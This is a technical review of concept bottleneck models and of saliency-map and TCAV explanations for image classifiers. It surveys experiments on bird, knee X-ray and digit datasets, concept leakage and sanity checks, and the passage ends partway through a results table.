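# Promises and pitfalls of black-box concept learning models for explainable image classification

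## Image classifiers that predict through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is an image classifier that works in two steps. It first scores a list of properties that people have named, such as "striped wings" or "bone spurs", and then computes the class of the image from those scores alone. A user can therefore take the scores as the reasons for the result. For example, the model classified a bird as an oriole because it scored the throat as black and the belly as yellow. A saliency map, the more familiar kind of explanation, marks the pixels that most affect a classifier's output. It can show that the throat mattered, but not that its black color was the reason. However, a series of experiments since 2021 has documented that concept scores can carry more information than their names suggest, in which case a user who relies on the names gets a misleading explanation of the prediction.

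An ordinary image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs one number per class. For a small grey picture of a handwritten digit, it takes in 784 numbers and outputs ten, the largest of which marks the predicted digit. The classifier computes these outputs through layers of arithmetic with many coefficients, which training adjusts until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. Nobody chooses what the intermediate numbers represent, and often they represent nothing that has a name. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports that channel 1660 in the next-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a widely used network for photographs, responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Researchers call such units polysemantic. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they are common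 enough that people who study the insides of networks increasingly look for patterns across many neurons instead of studying single ones.

Concept bottlenecks avoid the search. The designer reserves one unit for each concept and trains that unit to match human labels, an arrangement that Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, contrast with methods that look for concepts in a finished network. The price is that somebody has to supply the concept labels for the training images. The idea goes back at least to 2009, when two groups used it for faces and for animals, and end-to-end neural networks soon overtook those early versions in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived it with modern networks and gave it its present name and form:

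$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = h(\hat c) = h(g(x))$$

Here the concept encoder $g$ turns the image $x$ into a list of concept scores $\hat c$. The label predictor $h$ (many papers call it $f$) turns the scores into a class $\hat y$.

### One photograph, from pixels to species

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, published the complete scores for a photograph of a Baltimore oriole, a North American songbird. Their encoder is VGG-16, another standard image network, and it turns the photograph into 112 scores between 0 and 1. Their label predictor is a single linear layer. For each of 200 species $y$ it has a constant $b_y$ and 112 weights, and it computes

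$$s_y = b_y + \sum_{j=1}^{112} w_{yj}\,\hat c_j$$

The species with the highest sum is the prediction. A concept that scores 1 adds its full weight to the sum and a concept that scores 0 adds nothing, so the product $w_{yj}\hat c_j$ is what concept $j$ contributed to species $y$. Furby and colleagues computed the contributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides an output backwards among the inputs that produced it. On a single linear layer it comes down to these products. Some of the rows for the oriole:

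| Concept | Score | Share of the contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow underparts | 1.0 | 6.9% |
| Striped wing pattern | 1.0 | 6.6% |
| Multi-coloured tail | 1.0 | 6.3% |
| Grey bill | 1.0 | 6.0% |
| Yellow belly | 1.0 | 5.9% |
| Black throat | 1.0 | 5.0% |
| Blue forehead | 0.0 | 0.0% |

This is what a concept explanation looks like in practice, and it is less crisp than the oriole sentence in the opening paragraph. Twenty-four concepts score 1.0 and together account for about 95 percent of the total, but the five largest make up less than a third of it. (The running text of Furby and colleagues names a different top three, headed by white upperparts, which does not match their own full table.)

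The list of 112 concepts also has no entry for orange on any part of a bird, although an adult male Baltimore oriole is bright orange below. The closest color on the list is yellow. A concept set is incomplete if it lacks something needed to determine the class, and most concept sets outside the laboratory are probably incomplete.

### Birds, knees and digits

The oriole comes from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, or CUB, which Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and paid online workers marked each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups (belly colour has 15 options). The workers were not birders, and they disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow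 photographs were marked as having black wings, every crow was labelled that way. They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared, which is presumably why orange is missing.

That vote affects later experiments because it gave every photograph of a species the same 112 labels, whatever the photograph shows. Furby and colleagues point out that male and female mallards share one list even though they look quite different. A tail hidden behind a branch is still labelled striped or plain. An encoder could in principle get perfect concept scores by recognising the species and reproducing its list, without using the pixels that show the tail.

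The second collection, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), has 36,369 knee X-rays, each with a radiologist's grade for arthritis severity on a four-step scale. Its ten concepts, also graded by severity, cover signs such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing at particular places in the knee. Each X-ray has its own concept labels, so two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different concept labels.

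The third dataset, MNIST, contains small images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. It has no concept labels, so experimenters create them to suit the test (e.g. "is a 4", "is a 5"), which gives them full control over how the concepts relate to the class.

### Training the two parts

Each training example consists of an image $x_i$, its true concept labels $c_i$ and its class $y_i$. Training uses two penalties, called losses. $L_C$ measures how far the concept scores are from the concept labels, and $L_Y$ does the same for the class. For a yes-or-no concept, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.1 gives 2.30. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the losses.

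Independent training fits the two parts separately, each on true labels:

$$\min_g \sum_i L_C(g(x_i), c_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_h \sum_i L_Y(h(c_i), y_i)$$

The label predictor has then only ever received correct concepts, although in use it gets the encoder's predictions, errors included. Sequential training removes that mismatch. It fits $g$ in the same way, freezes it, and fits $h$ on what $g$ puts out:

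$$\min_h \sum_i L_Y(h(g(x_i)), y_i)$$

Joint training fits both at once:

$$\min_{g,h} \sum_i \big[\, L_Y(h(g(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda\, L_C(g(x_i), c_i) \,\big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept loss relative to the class loss. At zero, the concept labels have no effect and the model is an ordinary classifier with a narrow layer in the middle. As $\lambda$ grows very large, the result approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds, the values that gave the best class accuracy while the concepts stayed accurate. At 0.01, a change that raises the concept loss by 1 still reduces the total loss if it lowers the class loss by more than 0.01. The class loss can change the concept scores in this way only under joint training, because the other two procedures don't use it to train $g$.

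### Soft scores, hard scores and interventions

A hard concept score is either 0 or 1. A soft score is a real number, either a probability or a logit, which is the unbounded number that a network computes before converting it to a probability. Logits preserve differences that probabilities compress. For example, logits of 5 and 8 become nearly equal probabilities of 0.993 and 0.9997. In the sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues, the label predictor receives the logits.

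Two hard scores can form only four patterns, so a label predictor that takes two hard concepts as input can distinguish at most four kinds of image. Soft scores have no such limit. Two photographs that both count as "black throat" may score 0.97 and 0.71, and $h$ can use that difference to assign them to different species. The meanings of "hard" and "soft" vary slightly between papers. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a model hard if it predicts the class from concept predictions rounded to 0 or 1. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) reserve "hard" for models that are also independently trained, and "soft" for jointly trained models with probabilities.

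In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept score with their own value, and the label predictor recomputes the class. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct that concept's score and see whether the arthritis grade falls. For the knees, the correct value can be entered directly. For the birds, $h$ expects logits, which have no obvious correct value, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th or 5th percentile of the logits from the training data. They also changed related concepts together, reasonably assuming that a person who knows the wing colour would give it once rather than answer a separate question for every colour.

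An intervention changes a number inside the model without changing anything in the patient. Koh and colleagues give the hypothetical example of swelling that accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. Correcting the swelling score can still make the predicted grade more accurate, but that would not be evidence that treating the swelling helps the knee.

### What stays opaque, and three questions to ask

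A bottleneck makes one layer of the model readable, but it does not show how the encoder that feeds this layer computes its scores. The encoder is a large standard network. Koh and colleagues used Inception-v3 for the birds and ResNet-18 for the knees. In the title of *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021), "black-box" refers to this encoder, which the paper calls a concept learning model. The paper argues that the encoder's scores encode information beyond the concepts defined in advance. For the knees, the label predictor is also a small network with three layers, so the step from concepts to label cannot be read as a list of weights either.

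There are three separate questions about a concept score: whether it is accurate, whether it encodes information about only its own concept, and whether the prediction depends on it as the explanation claims.

Accuracy is the easiest to check. The independently trained model of Furby and colleagues got 96.85 percent of its concept labels right. That is good, but it slightly overstates how well the model detects concepts, because most concepts are absent from any given bird, and an encoder that marked everything absent would also do well. The AUC (area under the curve) avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.75 means the order is right in three out of four such pairs, while 0.5 is no better than chance.

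Concept scores leak when they carry information about the class, or about other concepts, that the true concept labels do not carry. The standard measure of this information is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If all ten digits are equally common, learning whether a digit is a 4 provides about 0.11 of the one bit needed to determine its parity, so a score for "is a 4" that provided half a bit would be leaking. Mahinpei and colleagues use AUC for a similar check. When concepts are unrelated in the data, a pure score should predict its own concept with an AUC near 1.0 and every other concept with an AUC near 0.5.

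High accuracy does not rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) makes this point in general terms, and Parisini and colleagues show it with a toy problem that has two yes-or-no concepts and a class that is "yes" if at least one concept is "yes". When scores are rounded at 0.5, a hard model and a jointly trained soft model with $\lambda = 1$ are about equally accurate on the first concept. Before rounding, however, the soft model's scores for that concept also vary with the second concept and with the class. When $\lambda$ is 0.01, the distribution of these scores resembles that of the class more than that of the first concept.

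The last question is how faithfully an explanation reflects what the prediction depends on. Accuracy does not guarantee faithfulness, as the oriole shows. Furby and colleagues ran the same photograph through their sequential model, which shares its encoder with the independent model and so detects the same concepts. It also predicted "Baltimore oriole". But yellow underparts, the largest positive contribution in the independent model, now counted against the species, and the absence of a yellow back counted in its favour. Furby and colleagues do not settle on a reason. A user shown only the detected concepts would have received the same explanation from both models.

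Researchers use different criteria to evaluate these models. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) ask whether we can tell which concepts matter for the class, whether the concepts alone are enough to predict it, and whether correcting them improves the prediction. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) uses class accuracy, concept accuracy and the response to corrections. Leakage is not a separate criterion there, which fits the paper's thesis that some leakage is harmless and even useful when the concept set is incomplete.

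## Saliency maps and concept explanations put to the test

A short program can compute a saliency map for almost any existing image classifier, without concept labels or special training. The extra work a concept bottleneck requires is justified only if concepts can explain something that marked pixels cannot. Researchers have tested whether they can, using networks for which they knew, at least approximately, which feature the prediction relied on. In most of these tests, they looked for concepts in an already trained network, so that the saliency map and the concept explanation could describe the same classifier.

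### How to compute a saliency map

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient. Let $z_k(x)$ be the logit that a network computes for class $k$ when its input is the image $x$. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, the map shows

$$M_{ij}(x) = \left|\frac{\partial z_k(x)}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

A gradient saliency map gives each pixel a value, which is the rate at which a class logit changes if that pixel changes slightly and all others stay the same. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the oriole logit by 0.03, the pixel gets the value 3. The map is the same size as the photograph. The same calculation works for any number inside a network, including a concept score.

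The gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, so it can be zero at a pixel that matters. Suppose the logit rises with a pixel's brightness up to 0.5 and then stays flat. At a brightness of 0.9 the derivative is zero, although darkening the pixel to 0.2 would lower the logit. Several variants are designed to fix this problem, known as saturation. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, and Integrated Gradients adds up the derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one. Other variants are designed to produce cleaner pictures. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero during the backward pass through the network. GradCAM starts from the last convolutional layer, where each unit covers a large patch of the image, and so produces a coarse map.

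All of these variants mark places, so they can highlight the oriole's throat but not identify its colour as what matters. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes this limit as showing "where" but not "what". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) identifies two more. Each map covers one photograph, so judging how much ears matter for the class "cat" requires looking through many maps and forming an overall impression. Users also cannot choose which concept a map addresses, so they can learn whether stripes matter only if the highlighted pixels happen to show it.

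### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

A more basic worry is that a saliency map may hardly depend on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, block by block from the output down, until nothing it had learned was left. They then compared the maps from before and after. They did this with Inception v3, trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

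Plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the network was randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same however much of it was random, and so did the maps of Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by GradCAM. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The bird was still visible in their maps after several blocks had been randomized, and the absolute values still correlated with the original map. But the correlation between the signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, which a person looking only at the pictures would have missed.

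In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained networks until they had memorised over 95 percent of the wrong labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. Gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps again changed a lot. Guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the Integrated Gradients maps for those of a working classifier.

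With gradient times input, even a completely random gradient yields a picture of the digit, because the background pixels are zero and stay zero when multiplied by the gradient. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no network or training data, and its output looked strikingly similar to the guided backpropagation maps. A map that highlights sensible parts of the object is therefore weak evidence about the classifier. An uninformative map can also do harm. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people who saw one predicted a classifier's decisions worse than people who saw no explanation.

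*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a method passes the randomisation test depends on the images as well as the method. It uses pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test, because its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. An edge detector would have outlined both objects. Most real photographs, however, contain one main object, so a map of the edges can look much like a map of the evidence for the label.

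### A direction for "striped"

Kim and colleagues proposed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method for answering questions about named concepts in a trained network without retraining it. The user collects photographs that show a concept, such as stripes, and a second set of random photographs. The program feeds both sets through the network and records the outputs, or activations, of all units in one chosen layer. Each photograph $x$ then has a list of activations $a(x)$, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

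A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the striped points from the random ones. The concept activation vector $v$ is the arrow of length 1 that stands at a right angle to this boundary and points to the striped side. Next, the program takes photographs of a class, such as zebras, and calculates for each one how the zebra logit would change if the activations moved slightly along the arrow:

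$$D_k(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{z_k(a(x) + \varepsilon v) - z_k(a(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla z_k(a(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $z_k$ is the same logit as before, now written as a function of the activations. The calculation is similar to the one for a gradient saliency map, except that all units of the layer change together, in the proportions that distinguish striped photographs from others. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's photographs for which $D_k(x)$ is positive.

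Take a layer with only two units, and suppose the classifier puts the boundary at $0.6\,a_1 + 0.8\,a_2 = 3$. A striped photograph with activations (4, 3) gives 4.8 and lies on the striped side. A random one with activations (1, 2) gives 2.2 and lies on the other. The concept activation vector is (0.6, 0.8). For four zebra photographs the calculation might then look like this:

| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Product with (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity |
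|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | 0.3 + 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 | −0.2 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. The third photograph counts as much as the first, although its sensitivity is only a tenth as large. If the third photograph's gradient were (1, −0.8), its sensitivity would be −0.04 and the score would drop to 0.5. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the sizes of the sensitivities instead of their signs.

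Any two sets of photographs produce some vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) makes a more direct comparison: it runs TCAV 20 times per concept and another 20 times with random images in place of the concept images, then reports the difference between the two averages. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that a vector's direction depends on which random images are drawn, so such repeats are necessary.

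Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used photograph classifiers and found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although the training labels did not include gender. They also examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease from pictures of the retina. The score for a type of aneurysm was fairly high for the mild grade, although doctors treat that sign as evidence of a more severe grade. This is consistent with the network's frequent grading of mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight for mild disease. A bright spot on a saliency map would not have shown her which sign was at fault.

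### Captions written into photographs

These findings are plausible, but the edge detector also looked like an explanation because its output was plausible. Kim and colleagues therefore built a test in which they could check the answer. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different probability that a random word replaced the correct caption. When every cab photograph carries the word "cab", a network can classify it from the picture, the word or both, and the training data don't determine which. To find out, Kim and colleagues tested the networks on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had relied on the picture.

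For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, even the network trained with captions that were always correct. For cucumbers, whether they relied more on the picture or the caption varied by network. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. The picture's score was high for cabs in all four networks. For cucumbers, both the picture's score and the accuracy on photographs without captions rose with the share of random captions.

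Fifty paid online workers then tried to get the same information from saliency maps. Each looked at four photographs of a class with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The maps came from Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, applied to the two extreme networks, whose captions were always right or always random. The workers identified the more important of the two inputs in 52 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one saliency method conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

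The experiment did not test the two methods in the same way. Kim and colleagues computed the TCAV scores and compared them with the truth themselves, but they tested the saliency maps by asking online workers to interpret them. The workers never saw any TCAV scores. The experimenters also knew that only the picture and the caption were in question, and supplied example images for exactly these two concepts. Someone auditing a real classifier usually doesn't have such a short list of concepts to test.

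### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested both kinds of explanation with and without this help. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, and added a hospital tag to every training image of the pre-puberty stage. The tag has no medical meaning, but a network can use it as a shortcut. In other versions the signal was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and they repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. To check that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as faulty if more than 85 percent of its predictions then switched to the class linked to the signal. For the sound networks used as a comparison,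 the figure was below 10 percent.

When an image contained the tag, the faulty networks' saliency maps marked it. Adebayo and colleagues measured how visually similar these maps were to an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones score well below 0.1. They then did the same for sound networks, whose maps should not have highlighted the tag.

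| Saliency method | Hand X-rays, faulty network | Hand X-rays, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dogs, the maps hardly distinguish a network that relies on the tag from one that ignores it, and the plain gradient ranks the two in the wrong order. A user who saw such a map would probably reject a sound classifier. Blur caused the opposite problem on the hand X-rays, where the maps of the faulty networks missed a signal that was present. Their similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.21.

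Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the maps would not alert a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without one. They state this more firmly than their numbers support, because for three of the four methods the maps of faulty and sound networks did differ on hand X-rays, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. But an ordinary user has no sound network for comparison, and a map cannot mark a tag that isn't in the image.

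TCAV did better when the user named the right concept. It detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, and gave no false positives on the sound networks. Without the right concept, it did not help. A radiologist marked six regions of the hand that doctors use to judge bone age, including the wrist and the finger joints, and the TCAV scores for these regions did not differ detectably between faulty and sound networks. Discovering concepts automatically helped little. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats these as candidate concepts. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

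They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only people who saw TCAV scores and had been warned about possible spurious signals rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2. With the same warning, the median was 3 for SmoothGrad users and 4 for people without any explanation. Without the warning, the median for TCAV users was also 3. The warning also lowered the TCAV users' median for the sound classifier from 4 to 3.

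*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the result for unknown signals. Its full title states that some explanations of finished networks may detect them, and the paper proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation on this task. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) draws a shortlist of possible biases from the network's own activations. It splits them into concept directions without labels, then checks how a training step would change each direction. A direction is a suspect if correcting missed cases would strengthen it and correcting false alarms would weaken it. A person still has to look at the suspects and decide what they are. According to *When more precision is worse* (2026), earlier studies found that concept explanations help people notice biases, but this is presumably harder when the irrelevant feature doesn't fit into a small patch of the image.

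### Sanity checks for concepts

TCAV relies on the vector for "striped" representing only stripes. But the user names the vector after the photos they collected, and the linear classifier will use anything that separates those photos from the comparison set. Nicolson and colleagues tested this assumption with Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. They trained one network on images in which colour and shape were unrelated, and another on images in which the only red shapes were triangles. The task was to recognise striped triangles of any colour.

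Only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores for the first network, but "red" also had a high score for the second. The second network almost certainly didn't use redness, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. Red and triangle appeared together in its training images, so their vectors pointed in similar directions, and the score for "red" included part of the effect of "triangle".

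In the two-unit layer, even a small overlap between the gradient and an irrelevant concept's vector can produce a perfect TCAV score. Suppose a class depends only on the first unit, with gradient (2, 0) for every photograph, and the concept vector is (0.1, 0.995). The sensitivity is then 0.2 for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1.0. The significance test checks whether a score is stable, so it doesn't catch this stable but misleading score.

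Results can also depend on the layer. Nicolson and colleagues found one shape concept that appeared to support a class in one layer and to count against it in the next, although the linear classifiers recognised the concept with over 93 percent accuracy in both. Complete disagreement was rare, but in 23 percent of the cases they checked on the artificial images, and 14 percent on ImageNet, at least a quarter of the layers showed the opposite effect from the rest. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) notes that TCAV can also misjudge what a network has learned if the network represents a concept in a way that no flat boundary can separate.

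Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and tested it for medical concepts that experts had labelled, such as irregular streaks. With random skin images as the contrast set, the linear classifiers were only 50 to 65 percent accurate, where guessing would give 50. With images that lacked the concept, accuracy was 60 to 75 percent, but concepts with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, often had the most similar vectors, probably because they shared a contrast set. The TCAV scores matched what a dermatologist would expect, with irregular features counting towards melanoma. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of medical vectors could produce meaningful scores. As with the edge detector, an explanation can match what experts believe without describing the network.

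*ICON decomposition* (2026) extends this criticism to concept vectors in general, arguing that they show whether a concept can be read from a layer, not whether the network relies on it. If age correlates with the outcome, a concept vector for age may seem important even when the network does not use age. Lee and colleagues give the same warning about probes, which are classifiers trained on a network's activations. *ICON decomposition* examines all concepts together instead of one at a time. On simulated data with known answers, it recovered their importance more accurately than seven other methods, but it can still only assess the concepts it is given.

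Methods that discover concepts automatically avoid fixed lists, and Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested them much as saliency maps were tested. They call an explanation faithful if the network's outputs can be recomputed from it. To test existing measures of faithfulness, they started with a perfect explanation, gave its concepts random importance values, and then made the concepts themselves random. A sound measure should give a worse score at each step. One measure still gave a perfect score when the importance values were random, because its formula ignores them. By another measure, the perfect explanation reproduced the predicted class for 9 percent of images and the fully random one for 98 percent. This measure trains its own small network to link concepts to outputs, and that network can evidently predict the class even from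 random concepts.

Kumar and Ahuja's own measure multiplies each concept's score by its importance and adds the products, which is roughly what a reader does with a table like the oriole's. They applied it to seven discovery methods on a photograph classifier, with five concepts per class. Five of the seven reproduced the predicted class for more than 90 percent of images. However, even the best method put about a fifth of the total probability on different classes than the network did, and the others misplaced between 38 and 93 percent. Although the measure covers only the last layer of a network and five concepts is a short explanation, the earlier reports of high faithfulness came from measures that were too lenient.

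Kumar and Ahuja also reject the popular test of deleting the most important pixels or concepts and measuring the drop in accuracy. It is unclear how to delete a concept completely without affecting others, and a photograph with a grey patch is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to it unpredictably. This objection applies to both saliency maps and concepts.

### What concepts add, and what depends on measuring them

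Concepts can express things that a saliency map cannot, regardless of how well they are measured. These include colour, texture and the absence of a feature, since a missing blue forehead has no pixels to mark. TCAV users can also choose which concepts to test, which is why people with the right suspicion could catch the faulty dog classifier. However, they learn only about the concepts they thought to test.

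Concept explanations used to have a clearer advantage over saliency maps in describing a whole class at once, but newer saliency methods have narrowed the gap. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines the maps of many images into a table of named image regions. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) works without named concepts. It divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and tests across a whole dataset whether the ranks differ between networks. Some methods now combine concepts and saliency maps. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) discover concept vectors automatically and draw a separate saliency map for each, showing where the concept appears and how it contributes to the prediction. They report better results than existing methods on benchmarks of faithfulness and concept quality.

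Whether a concept explanation is true depends entirely on how well the concept is measured. If the vector for "red" partly represents triangles, the statement "red matters" is false, and readers can't tell this from the statement alone. A concept bottleneck removes one source of error. In TCAV, the linear classifier that finds a concept is separate from the network, so the network may not use what the classifier found, whereas a bottleneck's label predictor uses only the concept scores. Kumar and Ahuja even write that building the explanation into the model makes faithfulness checks unnecessary. This is true of how much each score contributes to the prediction. If the explanation lists the "black throat" score as 5 percent of the oriole's total, that figure is accurate, but the score may still not measure black throats.

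## The first concept bottlenecks on knee X-rays and birds, and the first doubts

Before 2020, concept bottlenecks had been less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggested that readable models had to be less accurate. Koh and colleagues tested this on the knee X-rays and the birds by comparing the three ways of training a bottleneck with a standard network that had the same layers but was trained without the concept labels.

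For the knees, they measured the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. The arthritis grade runs from 0 to 3, and a model that is always off by half a grade has an RMSE of 0.5. For the birds, they counted the photographs that a model assigned to the wrong species.

| Model | Knee grade, RMSE | Wrong bird species | Knee concepts, RMSE | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
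| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The standard network has no concept scores, so Koh and colleagues got the concept errors in its row by fitting linear models to its activations after it was trained, much as TCAV does.

On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the training data. On the birds, independent and sequential training raised the error by six to seven percentage points, and joint training avoided most of that increase. The best bird classifier had no bottleneck but learned the concepts as a side task. Its species error was 16.2 percent, so the bottleneck caused the added error even though the concept labels helped.

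Koh and colleagues took the low concept errors as a sign that each score measured the concept it was named after. They cautioned in a footnote that a model can learn spurious correlations and still get high concept accuracy if the test images contain the same correlations, and most of the later doubts are about this problem.

### Correcting the scores

Accurate concepts should also make corrections useful. To imitate a radiologist correcting the model, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted knee concepts with the values in the dataset, starting with those whose correction had helped most on a separate set of X-rays. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the RMSE of the predicted grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

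Without corrections, the independent model was slightly worse than the other two, but with all ten concepts corrected it was the best, because its label predictor was the only one trained on true concept values, the kind that corrections supply.

Koh and colleagues trained another joint knee model with $\lambda$ at 0.01 instead of 1, so that the grade counted for much more than the concepts. When they gave this model the true concepts, its error rose slightly. Its label predictor evidently relied on information in the predicted concept scores that the true values did not contain. Corrections also helped less when the label predictor was a single linear layer, although accuracy before correction was about the same. Koh and colleagues could not explain why the corrections helped less.

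For the birds, they corrected whole groups of concepts in random order, and it took several groups to produce a large gain. The independent model again gained most. The joint model, whose label predictor takes logits, did not improve. A version that passed on probabilities did respond to corrections, but without them it got 22.4 percent of the species wrong instead of 19.9. (A figure caption in Margeloiu and colleagues has this backwards and credits the sequential and joint models with the better response. The text of both papers agrees on the independent model.)

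The bird corrections were also easier than real ones would be. The "true" values came from the species lists, so every correction gave the model information about the species that didn't depend on the photograph. Koh and colleagues corrected only visible parts and still call the results optimistic, because real experts make mistakes and birds of the same species differ.

### Birds on new backgrounds

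A bottleneck might also protect against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto pictures of places. In the training images, each species had its own kind of place, so all robins might appear against the sky. In the test images, they shuffled the pairing, so the robins might appear on a grassy plain.

The standard network got the species wrong 62.7 percent of the time, and the bottleneck models between 48.2 and 49.6 percent. The bottleneck models did better because many species share each concept. Birds with black wings appear in front of many backgrounds, so the background is a poor clue to black wings even when it is a perfect clue to the species. Koh and colleagues note that this advantage depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and test.

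The protection was partial. The encoders got about 7 percent of the concept labels wrong on the new backgrounds, twice the rate for ordinary photographs. The comparison is rough because the training images also differed. Still, the encoders had presumably used the background to some extent, although none of the 112 concepts describes it.

### One concept at a time

Margeloiu and colleagues looked for a case in which a model that really relied on its concepts ought to do badly. They trained knee models with only one concept each, so that the label predictor received a single number per X-ray. One sign of arthritis is rarely enough to determine the grade. For comparison, they gave a label predictor the radiologist's own value for the same concept. Five of the ten concepts, and all ten together, gave these errors for the grade:

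| Concepts in the model | True values | Independent | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only no. 1 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Only no. 3 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Only no. 6 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
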